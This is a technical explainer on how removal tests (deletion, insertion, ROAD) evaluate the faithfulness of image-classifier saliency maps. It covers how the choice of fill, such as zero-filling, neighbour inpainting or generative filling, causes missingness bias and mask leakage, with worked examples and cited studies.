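# In-distribution replacement in tests of explanation faithfulness, and its effect on detecting spurious correlations

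## What a removal test measures

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class it has learned, such as "dog" or "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network labeled a particular photograph "dog". Researchers have built many methods for explaining a classifier's output after the fact. A removal test checks such an explanation by removing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and recording what happens to the output.

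Most of what follows uses one example, a photograph of a dog on a lawn with a photographer's watermark in an upper corner. A classifier gives it a probability of 0.95 for "dog". That probability may depend on the dog, but it may also depend on the lawn, or on the watermark if most of the watermarked pictures in the training data happened to show dogs.

A saliency map gives each part of an input (a pixel, a patch or, in text, a word) a score for how much it mattered to one prediction. For images, the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. The procedure that makes the map is called an attribution method. Some attribution methods compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, runs each masked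 copy through the classifier, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction, so users need a way to tell which map to trust.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers keep confusing the two, and that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who knew what the model depended on wouldn't need the explanation. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere.

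Suppose one map of the dog photograph covers the dog's head and another covers the watermark. If the classifier depends on the watermark, the second map is the faithful one, even though most people would prefer the first. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes heatmaps that cover a lesion in a breast scan although altering the lesion hardly changes the prediction. It also describes the reverse case, in which a faithful map is no use to a clinician because the model relies on something other than the disease.

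Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map's appearance can be badly misleading. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from some methods, such as plain gradients, changed. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same, even though the network had lost what it learned in training. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which would outline the dog without using a model or training data.

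Comparing the map with a box that a person has drawn around the dog doesn't solve this. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the road to recognise a car. Comparison with a box around the car would penalise a map that correctly marks the road. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports location scores and removal scores side by side and treats them as measuring different things. Nobody can observe the dependence itself, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point for text models. For images, the most popular proxies are removal tests.

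### Deletion and insertion, step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the general procedure, and Petsiuk and colleagues later gave it the form and the names now in common use. The deletion test goes like this:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by their saliency score, highest first.
2. Replace the first few per cent with something else and leave the rest alone.
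3. Run the altered picture through the same classifier and write down the probability of the class under explanation, here "dog".
4. Carry on down the ranking until nothing of the original is left, plot the probability against the share removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a small area is good. The insertion test instead starts with every pixel replaced, restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and records how fast the probability recovers, so a large area is good.

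A test can remove the ranked pixels in either of two orders. Most relevant first (MoRF), the order in the list above, checks whether the pixels at the top of the ranking matter. Least relevant first (LeRF) checks whether the pixels at the bottom are dispensable. If the map is faithful, the probability under LeRF should stay close to its starting value until very little of the picture remains.

With invented but typical values for the dog photograph, removed in five steps, the curves might look like this:

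| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, most relevant first | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.236 |
| Random ranking | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.540 |
| Good ranking, least relevant first | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.788 |

The trapezoidal rule gives the area as the step width times the sum of the four middle values and half of each end value. For the top row that is 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.236. The random row is the control. Without one, a removal test is hard to interpret, because every ranking ends at the same fully replaced picture and every curve eventually falls. Samek and colleagues also proposed measuring the gap between the two orders, which is 0.788 − 0.236 = 0.552 here and averages zero for a random ranking.

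Real results can separate a method from a random ranking just as clearly. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, had a deletion area of 0.081 over 200 test images, against 0.211 for a random ranking, and an insertion area of 0.888 against 0.605. Differences between competing methods tend to be much smaller. Petsiuk and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photo collection and measured deletion areas of 0.1076 for their own method and 0.1232 for Grad-CAM, and insertion areas of 0.7267 and 0.6766. A distortion too small to make a good map look random could still reverse the ranking of two good maps.

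Insertion is less of an independent check than it seems, because restoring the top 20% of the pixels to a fully replaced picture gives the same picture as removing the bottom 80% from the original. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) shows that inserting the most relevant pixels first is therefore equivalent to deleting the least relevant first, once the test runs through all the pixels. *READ* (2026), a work on explaining video models, leaves out the least-relevant-first deletion test for that reason. The two tests are equivalent only if they use the same replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant for deletion but started insertion from a blurred picture, so their two scores differ by more than the order.

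Readers of a published score first need to check whether higher or lower is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion" score computed by removing the least relevant pixels first, so higher is better. It takes the area over percentages from 0 to 90, so a perfect score is near 90 rather than 1. Samek and colleagues scored the average drop below the starting value, where higher is also better, and stopped after 15.7% of the image. Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15% because the altered picture looks less like a real one with every step. They also recorded the raw class score instead of the probability. The probabilities of all classes must sum to one, so the probability of "dog" can fall simply because the evidence for "cat" went up.

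### The fill

Most of the problems with removal tests start in step 2, which replaces pixels "with something else". Most models need every input to produce an output. An ordinary image classifier, for example, can't process a photograph with missing pixels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes the general point that anyone who wants to remove a feature must therefore first choose a convention for what removal means.

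The fill, also called the baseline or the imputation, is what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, write it as a function Π(x, u), where x is the image and u is the set of removed positions. The function returns a complete image that matches x outside u and follows some rule inside u. If u is the corner containing the watermark, the test compares f(x), the classifier's output for the original photograph, with f(Π(x, u)). Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the operation into a mask M that marks the removed pixels and an operator that fills them in using only the mask and the surviving pixels, so the removed values play no part in the fill. Π(x, u) is more general because it also allows fills such as blur, which uses the removed values and may therefore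 leave some of the removed content behind.

Three families of fill matter most:

- Zero-filling puts a fixed value, such as zero, black or the dataset mean, in place of every removed pixel.
- Neighbour filling computes the new values from the pixels around the hole, as Rong and colleagues do with a linear rule and some added noise.
- Generative filling has a trained generative model produce new content for the hole, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, do with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators.

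In the dog photograph, these would give roughly a black rectangle, a smooth patch in the background's colours, and a patch of newly painted, textured background.

A good fill should remove the information in the region and keep the picture in-distribution, meaning like the data the model was trained on. Samek and colleagues stated both requirements in 2015, and Picard and colleagues later turned them into measurements. Zhu and colleagues add that whether a picture is in-distribution should be judged by the model under test rather than by eye, because the model can behave normally on a picture that looks odd to people. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, and none of the existing fills that Picard and colleagues tested met both.

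### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. The watermark would be one if it came from a photographer whose pictures are mostly of dogs. The photographer would then be a common cause of the watermark and the label. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) defines confounding as an unobserved variable that influences both a feature and the target. Its medical examples are chest tubes and the markers that technicians place on X-ray images, which a model may use in place of signs of disease. Such a model scores well until it is used on data in which the association has changed.

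Finding spurious cues is one of the main reasons people make saliency maps, but a map that highlights a watermark is weak evidence that the model relies on it. In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, the maps highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been informative in training. A removal test can provide stronger evidence. If replacing the watermarked corner lowers the score for "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55, and the new content did not itself lower the score, then the prediction depends on that region.

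The drop shows only that the model depends on the watermark, not that the dependence is spurious. Replacing the dog's head might produce the same drop, and the tester needs knowledge of the data to tell which dependence is a mistake. The absence of a drop is even weaker evidence, because if the dog and the watermark are each enough to produce the answer, removing either one alone may change almost nothing. The curve also can't isolate the effect of a watermark that covers 2% of the picture, because the first step in the table above removes it along with much of whatever else ranked highly. The tester has to remove the corner containing the watermark separately.

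### One drop, two possible causes

It is hard to establish that the replacement itself did not affect the output. If the tester blacked out the corner and the probability fell to 0.55, the classifier may have lost the watermark it depended on. Its output may also have shifted because a picture with a hard-edged black rectangle is unlike anything in its training data. The test returns only one number, and Zhu and colleagues stress that the procedure cannot distinguish between these causes.

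The second cause can have a very large effect. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network that they trained from scratch on pictures degraded in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of what a classifier needs. Much of the first network's drop in accuracy probably came from the degraded pictures being unlike those it was trained on.

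An out-of-distribution replacement can also hide the differences that the test is supposed to detect. Poolpol and colleagues removed patches from breast scans in order of saliency and filled them with a "black" value well below anything in their test data. A random ranking had a deletion area of 0.355 and six attribution methods fell between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely separated them. When they used the darkest value in each scan instead, with the same model and saliency maps, the random ranking's area rose to 0.476 and the six methods fell between 0.323 and 0.388.

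Insertion has a version of this problem because it starts with a picture made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score comes from strongly out-of-distribution pictures, whereas deletion accumulates 80% of its score before the pictures become strongly out-of-distribution.

The fill can also push the probability up. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas may be classified as "balloon", and Zhu and colleagues point out that blacking out part of a black cat can make the picture more like a black cat. A systematic shift caused by the fill rather than the lost content is called missingness bias. A more natural fill should reduce this bias, but it can also cause an error in the opposite direction. Zhu and colleagues caution that generative models may paint in new evidence for the class under test. If the model that repairs the dog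 photograph has learned that such pictures carry a watermark in the corner, it may put the watermark back, and the probability will stay at 0.95 however much the classifier depends on the watermark.

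## What goes wrong when a removed region is set to zero

Zero-filling is the simplest fill, and the original case for it was sensible enough. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a neural network is mostly a chain of weighted sums. If the network adds no constants to those sums, and its nonlinear steps turn zero into zero, then an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every class. Real networks add constants, but their output for an all-zero input is often still close to zero, which makes the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the attribution method Integrated Gradients, adds that a black image signifies the absence of objects.

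Both arguments are about an entirely black image, but a removal test mostly uses photographs with some black squares in them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) points out that black is an arbitrary choice when only part of the input is masked. Black squares cause two separate problems, because the colour itself affects the classifier's prediction and a photograph with black squares in it is out-of-distribution. Using a different colour may fix the first problem but not the second.

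The colour that zero represents also depends on the preprocessing. Many image pipelines subtract the dataset's mean colour before the image reaches the model, so a zero in the model's input is mid-grey, not black. A tester should check which one the code produces.

### Black is a colour

The black-cat problem that Zhu and colleagues describe affects white cats too. Blacking out part of a white cat replaces white fur with something like black fur, so the score for "black cat" may rise. Inputs other than pixels have the same problem. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a hypothetical medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If the tester sets that input to zero to mark it as missing, the model receives a fatally low reading.

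A blacked-out region can itself be evidence for the class being tested. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects black as a replacement for missing pixels in photographs of skin lesions because black is strongly associated with melanoma.

When a tester covers an object to find out whether a model relies on the background, setting the covered region to zero can make that reliance look smaller or larger than it is. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the labeled object covered. With the bird blacked out, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, a related species. A tester would therefore underestimate how much the bird's surroundings contribute to the "prairie grouse" prediction. Sunglasses are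 often black already, so black fill leaves much of the object in place, including its outline, and the network still recognizes them. In that case, the tester would overestimate the contribution of the surroundings.

A black fill can also conceal a mistake in the saliency map. Integrated Gradients gives pixel *i* the score

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the image, x′ is a baseline image that stands for absence, and the integral averages the gradient over all the blends between the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that many implementations still use an all-zero baseline by default. If that baseline is black, then xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, and the pixel gets a score of zero however steep the gradient is. Suppose the dog on the lawn is a black Labrador. The map leaves the dog blank. A removal test that paints pixels black then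 finds that painting the dog black changes almost nothing, and so appears to confirm the map. The map and the test agree only because both treat black as absent.

### Pictures unlike any in the training data

Filling the removed region with magenta would avoid most of these accidents, but training doesn't constrain what the network outputs for an image with a magenta patch.

Zhu and colleagues used an automatic detector to measure how strange the altered pictures from deletion and insertion tests are compared with ordinary validation photographs. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random altered picture as stranger than a random ordinary one, was 0.897 with a ResNet-50 and 0.878 with a vision transformer, where guessing would give 0.5.

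They also used Kendall's τ to check whether the class probability falls steadily during a deletion test. It is 1 for a curve that falls at every step and near 0 for one with no trend. Across eleven attribution methods on the ResNet-50, τ ranged from 0.20 to 0.79, with Integrated Gradients and two related methods lowest at about 0.2. Inaccurate maps may explain some of the low values, since removing pixels that don't matter doesn't produce a steady fall either. But the probability often rose again after the test removed pixels marked as important, which is hard to interpret.

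### Measuring missingness bias

Nobody can isolate missingness bias, the shift caused by the fill itself, in a single picture, but over a whole dataset it appears as a drift towards particular classes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, set out a measure of that drift. Take the model's top class for every clean picture and work out how often each class comes up. Call these frequencies q. Then mask randomly chosen patches in the pictures, repeat the count, and call the new frequencies p. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

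D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ),

which is zero when the two sets of frequencies agree and grows as the masked predictions pile up in classes that used to be rarer.

One of their models sorts brain scans into "tumour" and "healthy", and under masking it drifts towards "healthy". With invented numbers, suppose it predicts each class for half of the clean scans, and after masking it predicts "healthy" for 90% of them. The bias is then

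0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

A milder drift, to 60% "healthy", would give only 0.020. If every masked scan came out "healthy", the value would be ln 2, or 0.693, which is the maximum for two evenly split classes.

The measure compares only totals, so a model that switched its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" on fifty scans and from "healthy" to "tumour" on fifty others would score zero. It also becomes infinite if the model predicts a class on masked pictures that it never predicted on clean ones. This can easily happen with a thousand classes and a small sample, and the usual remedy is to add a small count to every class. Most importantly, a drift need not come from the fill, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer if the masking has covered the tumour. To address this, Sridhar and colleagues masked none of the central patches, where a tumour is most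 likely to be, and the drift persisted.

### ResNet-50 and the crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues named missingness bias, and their 2022 experiments are still the standard demonstration of it. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation images into 196 square patches and removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For a ResNet-50, they removed a patch by painting it black.

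With half the patches blacked out at random, the network's predictions concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the pictures, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In one example, the network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Scattered black squares do look like a crossword, but that prediction describes the blacked-out patches rather than what remains of the photograph.

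Predictions flipped quickly in all three removal orders, even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was removed, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Replacing patches with the mean colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results as black, so the problem isn't specific to black. Blurring the patches had a smaller effect, but the researchers could still roughly tell what was in a fully blurred picture. Other convolutional networks behaved like the ResNet-50, and very large patches reduced the effect without eliminating it.

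The bias also affects saliency maps. LIME, a widely used attribution method, replaces random patches of an image with a fill, fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which patches remain, and uses the linear model's weights as the map. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full intensity, and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would.

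They then ran a removal test on four rankings of the patches: the LIME map for the ResNet-50 itself, one from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random ranking. Removing patches in each of the four orders flipped the ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. Because LIME had used the same kind of fill to make the maps, this result alone doesn't show whether the test was insensitive or the maps were bad. Either way, a tester with this network and this fill could not have told a good map from a random one.

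Balasubramanian and Feizi found a case in which a random ranking scores better than a saliency ranking. They removed patches from ImageNet pictures and measured the area under the ResNet-50's accuracy curve, where a lower area means more damage. With black fill, the area was 0.181 for random removal and 0.340 for removing the most salient patches first. Filling with the mean colour also reversed the expected order, with 0.240 for random and 0.374 for most salient first. Their explanation is that random removal scatters black squares across the picture, whereas the most salient patches tend to sit together and leave one connected hole. When they removed irregular segments that follow the contents of the picture, the expected order returned, at 0.395 for random and 0.124 for most salient first. It also returned with square patches when they kept the removed pixels out of the network's computations.

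### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so a removed region has to be filled with some pixel values. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and attaches a code for the patch's position. Its later layers can take any number of tokens, so the tester can remove a patch without filling the gap by deleting its token and leaving the others with their original position codes.

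Attention masking gets the same result without changing the number of tokens. In each layer, a token takes in a weighted average of information from the others. The softmax function computes the weights by exponentiating a set of scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the weights add up to one. Setting a removed patch's score to a very large negative number makes its weight effectively zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they still add up to one.

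Jain and colleagues ran their tests on a small vision transformer, ViT-S, and dropped tokens instead of blacking out patches. The predicted classes stayed almost evenly spread, and the model usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were removed. Dropping tokens requires no fill colour, so LIME no longer depended on one. In the removal test on four rankings, the transformer's own LIME map now changed predictions fastest, followed by the map from a second transformer. The ResNet-50's map and the random ranking had little effect.

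This comparison changes the network as well as the method of removal. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the ViT-S and found far less bias than in the ResNet-50, though more than when they dropped the tokens. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself, which seems to be less affected by black squares.

*LibraGrad* (2024), a work on attribution for vision transformers, leaves masked patches out instead of blacking them out, for two further reasons. First, blacking out something that is already black doesn't remove it. Second, a transformer may use a patch to store intermediate results that have little to do with what the patch shows, and it can still do this when the patch is black. But this also means that if deleting a blank patch of sky lowers the score, the model may have lost working space rather than evidence.

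Dropping tokens also leaves the input out-of-distribution, because a model trained only on complete pictures has never received 40 tokens in place of 196. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed random patches and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the full picture. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most removal methods kept predictions close to the originals. As more patches were removed, the predictions of models without special training moved further away, under attention masking as well as other methods. Sridhar and colleagues report that on one of their three medical image datasets, attention masking lowered missingness bias only from 0.170 to 0.150.

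Tokens correspond to fixed squares of the image, usually 16 pixels wide, and a watermark will rarely line up with them. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that touched the region they wanted to remove, so this also removed some of the image around it.

### Four replacements on breast scans

In a breast MRI study published in September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues applied both attention masking and methods closely related to zero-filling to the same model. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from ODELIA, a public challenge dataset, each labeled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained on 792 scans, validated on 114 and tested on 116. Their classifier passes each two-dimensional slice of a scan through a vision transformer, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction.

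The study tested seven attribution methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the transformer's attention weights and give the same map for every class. The other five, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, use gradients and give a separate map for each class. The comparison of replacements covers these five methods and includes two versions of GMAR, which makes six sets of maps.

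The team had rescaled the intensities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and used −10 for "black" and +10 for "white", both outside the range of the test scans. Zero would have been an average grey, so the black fill is more extreme than ordinary zero-filling. The other two replacements were the lowest intensity in each scan and attention masking. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

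| Replacement | Random ranking | Six sets of maps | Best maps' lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (−10) | 0.355 | 0.346 to 0.358 | 0.009 |
| White (+10) | 0.409 | 0.332 to 0.383 | 0.077 |
| Scan's own minimum | 0.476 | 0.323 to 0.388 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 to 0.417 | 0.176 |

The random column changes the most between black fill and attention masking. The area for random removal rises from 0.355 to 0.512, while the area for Gradient Attention Rollout falls only from 0.346 to 0.336. Black patches lowered the model's confidence wherever they were, so removing patches at random looked about as effective as removing the important ones. Filling patches with the scan's own minimum value recovered most of the separation, and it takes one line of code and no access to the model's internals. The paper doesn't explain why white separated the methods better than black,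 but both values are equally far from the mean, so distance from the data is evidently not all that matters.

In the table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under all four replacements, and their confidence intervals overlapped each time. The replacement mainly affected whether their lead over random was visible. This supports a narrower claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The paper also gives inconsistent areas for GMAR with attention masking, 0.412 in one table and about 0.446 in another.

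The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The researchers reply that faithfulness concerns what a model depends on, however well it performs, which is correct by definition. But a classifier that is often wrong may also be unsure of its answers, which leaves its curves less room to fall. For that reason, and because this is one model tested on 116 scans, the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to other models. A wider gap also doesn't prove that attention masking ranks the maps correctly, because nobody knows the correct ranking.

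### When zero-filling is harmless

Setting removed input to zero does no harm when zero means absence in the data. In a table of word counts, zero means that the word does not occur, which is what removal should mean. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes a related argument for text models that represent words as vectors. Training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so an all-zero vector is a reasonable substitute for an unimportant word, even though no real word has that vector.

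The replacement value has to be ordinary in the place where the tester puts it, not just common in the images, and about equally ordinary in every class. Brain scans contain plenty of black around the head, but a black square inside the brain is unusual, and the black patches that Sridhar and colleagues used pushed predictions towards "healthy". Black is also common in photographs of skin lesions, but there it is a sign of melanoma.

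*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends checking that the model's score for the baseline image is close to zero. This check is worth doing, but it doesn't show that the baseline is a suitable fill for a removal test, which replaces only part of the image. A model can give a fully black image a near-zero score for "dog" and still give a half-black photograph of a dog a high score for "crossword puzzle".

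Zero-filling is also much safer if the model's training included masked pictures. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers to reproduce their original predictions when random patches were missing, using attention masking in one version and zeroed patches in the other. The two versions performed about equally well, and both beat every method without fine-tuning, whatever share of the picture was missing. After such training, the model treats a zeroed patch as unknown, and attention masking loses its advantage. Jain and colleagues got a similar result by retraining a ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out. The removal test could then distinguish the four rankings, and the network's own map came first.

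Some models have already been trained on partly masked images. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that common training recipes paste grey rectangles over images to make the network more robust, and a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy when they greyed out patches. Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only random crops and flips, so their figures probably overstate the bias in a model with a more elaborate recipe. Checking the training recipe therefore helps when choosing a fill. Even when a model has been trained with masks, the outline of the removed region may reveal the class. If the original training did not include masks, adding them afterwards means testing a different model from the one in use.

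## Filling a removed region from its neighbours

Neighbour filling adapts to each part of the picture, so a hole in a lawn is filled with green and a hole in the sky with blue. Researchers were using it in removal tests by 2020. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, used a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visual artefacts. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) used Telea's 2004 inpainting algorithm.

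The best-known version is ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is a removal test that fills the removed region by noisy linear imputation and does not retrain the classifier. In its original form, it measures the classifier's accuracy over a whole test set rather than the class probability for one picture.

### Noisy linear imputation

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes. In it, Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. They therefore treat each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

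removed pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

A diagonal neighbour is two steps away on the grid instead of one, so it gets half the weight. The weights add up to one, since 4/6 + 4/12 = 1. The fill then takes four steps:

1. Write one such equation for every removed pixel.
2. Put in the values of the neighbours that survive. A neighbour that is also missing stays in the equation as an unknown.
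3. Solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to each solution.

The values of adjacent missing pixels have to be solved for together because each appears in the other's equation. The system is sparse (each equation contains only a few unknowns), so a computer can solve it quickly even when most of the image is missing.

Suppose a grey picture has a brightness of 60 on the left and 120 on the right, with a sharp vertical edge between them. The tester removes two pixels that sit side by side across the edge, *a* on the left and *b* on the right. Three of *a*'s direct neighbours are 60 and the fourth is *b*. Two of its diagonal neighbours are 60 and two are 120. This gives

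a = (60 + 60 + 60 + b)/6 + (60 + 60 + 120 + 120)/12 = 60 + b/6,

and in the same way

b = (120 + 120 + 120 + a)/6 + (120 + 120 + 60 + 60)/12 = 90 + a/6.

Before noise is added, the solution is a ≈ 77 and b ≈ 103. The step across the edge shrinks from 60 to about 26, so the edge is softer but still in the right place, whereas zero-filling would have put a black dash across it.

The fill does not use the removed values, so a white speck at *a* and *b* would disappear completely. A blur would only obscure it, and *IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, objects to blurring for this reason.

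Before noise is added, every filled pixel lies between the darkest and brightest surviving pixels around the hole, because it is an average of its neighbours. The fill also reproduces an even gradient of brightness exactly, however large the hole, because each pixel on such a gradient already equals the average of its neighbours. Removing a patch of clear sky therefore changes very little apart from the noise, whereas a removed patch of grass stays green but no longer shows individual blades.

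Without the noise, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, which real pixels rarely do. A network trained on such pictures could learn to recognise filled pixels by this regularity.

### Mask leakage

If a network can recognise the filled pixels, the shape of the removed region may reveal the class. This problem, called mask leakage, mainly affects tests such as ROAR (Remove and Retrain), in which Hooker and colleagues remove the top-ranked pixels from pictures and then train a new classifier on them.

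Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map marks the object, so the tester removes it and fills the hole with grey. A classifier retrained on these pictures soon learns that a grey hole on the left means "left", and its accuracy stays at 100%. The test rates a map as faithful if accuracy falls, so a map that marks the object exactly gets the worst possible score.

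Gevaert and colleagues also warned that the shape or location of the filled regions can be informative after retraining. Rong and colleagues derived an equation for this effect, in which C is the class, M is the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ is the filled picture. The mutual information I(x′; C) is the number of bits of information the filled picture gives about the class. The conditional mutual information I(C; x′ | M) is the number of bits the picture adds when the mask is already known.

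The picture and the mask together carry a certain amount of information about the class. The total is the same whether one counts the mask first or the picture first:

I(C; M) + I(C; x′ | M) = I(C; x′) + I(C; M | x′).

Moving the last term to the other side gives Rong and colleagues' result:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

or, in their terms,

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator.

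The outcome is the information available to a retrained classifier, which limits its accuracy. With two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is 50% with zero bits, between 75% and 89% with half a bit, and 100% with one bit. The feature information comes from the surviving pixel values and is the only term the test is supposed to measure. The mask information comes from the shape of the removed region alone. The mitigator is the information the mask would still add if the filled picture were already known, so it is large when the fill hides the mask well.

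In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information. After the tester removes the object, the feature information is 0 and the mask information is 1. Grey fill leaves the mask visible, so the mitigator is 0 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the fill left no trace, the mitigator would be 1, the outcome would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the retrained classifier would have to guess, as it should.

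Changing the fill doesn't change the mask information, because the saliency map determines the mask. It can only increase the mitigator, by making the mask harder to infer. Even a very good fill can't always hide the mask completely. If the surviving pixels and the mask both depend on the class, they must share at least the information that comes from that dependence.

When the tester removes the least relevant pixels first, a map scores better if accuracy stays high, so leakage raises the score. Rong and colleagues describe a useless map that removes pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained classifier could infer the class from the position of the removed pixels, and the map would get a perfect score. Leakage has the opposite effect when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first, because high accuracy then lowers the score.

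Retraining a classifier on masked pictures risks mask leakage, because the classifier can learn what the masks mean. If the tester doesn't retrain it, the risk is distribution shift, because the masked pictures are unlike those it was trained on. Masks can also leak information without retraining, since a classifier may already recognise an object by its outline. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports tests of eight simple fills in the attribution method LIME, including one using the average colour of the neighbouring regions. LIME had trouble judging a region's importance when the region's shape gave away its contents or when the fill resembled the original. On a photograph of a band-aid, none of the eight fills led LIME to rank the band-aid first.

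### The CIFAR-10 experiments

To measure how much real saliency masks leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They made maps with eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, and three variants of each that combine maps from several noisy copies of the picture.

They then trained a classifier on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, so the pattern of removed pixels was nearly as informative as the photographs. They also trained a small network to tell filled pixels from original ones. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was the mean colour, but was much less accurate with noisy linear imputation.

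Comparing two of the eight methods shows how leakage affects a ranking. Both are variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of an image. The figures are accuracies after Rong and colleagues removed the most relevant half of the pixels and retrained the classifier, so lower is better.

| Fill | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
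| Mean colour | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Noisy linear imputation | 67.5% | 70.5% |

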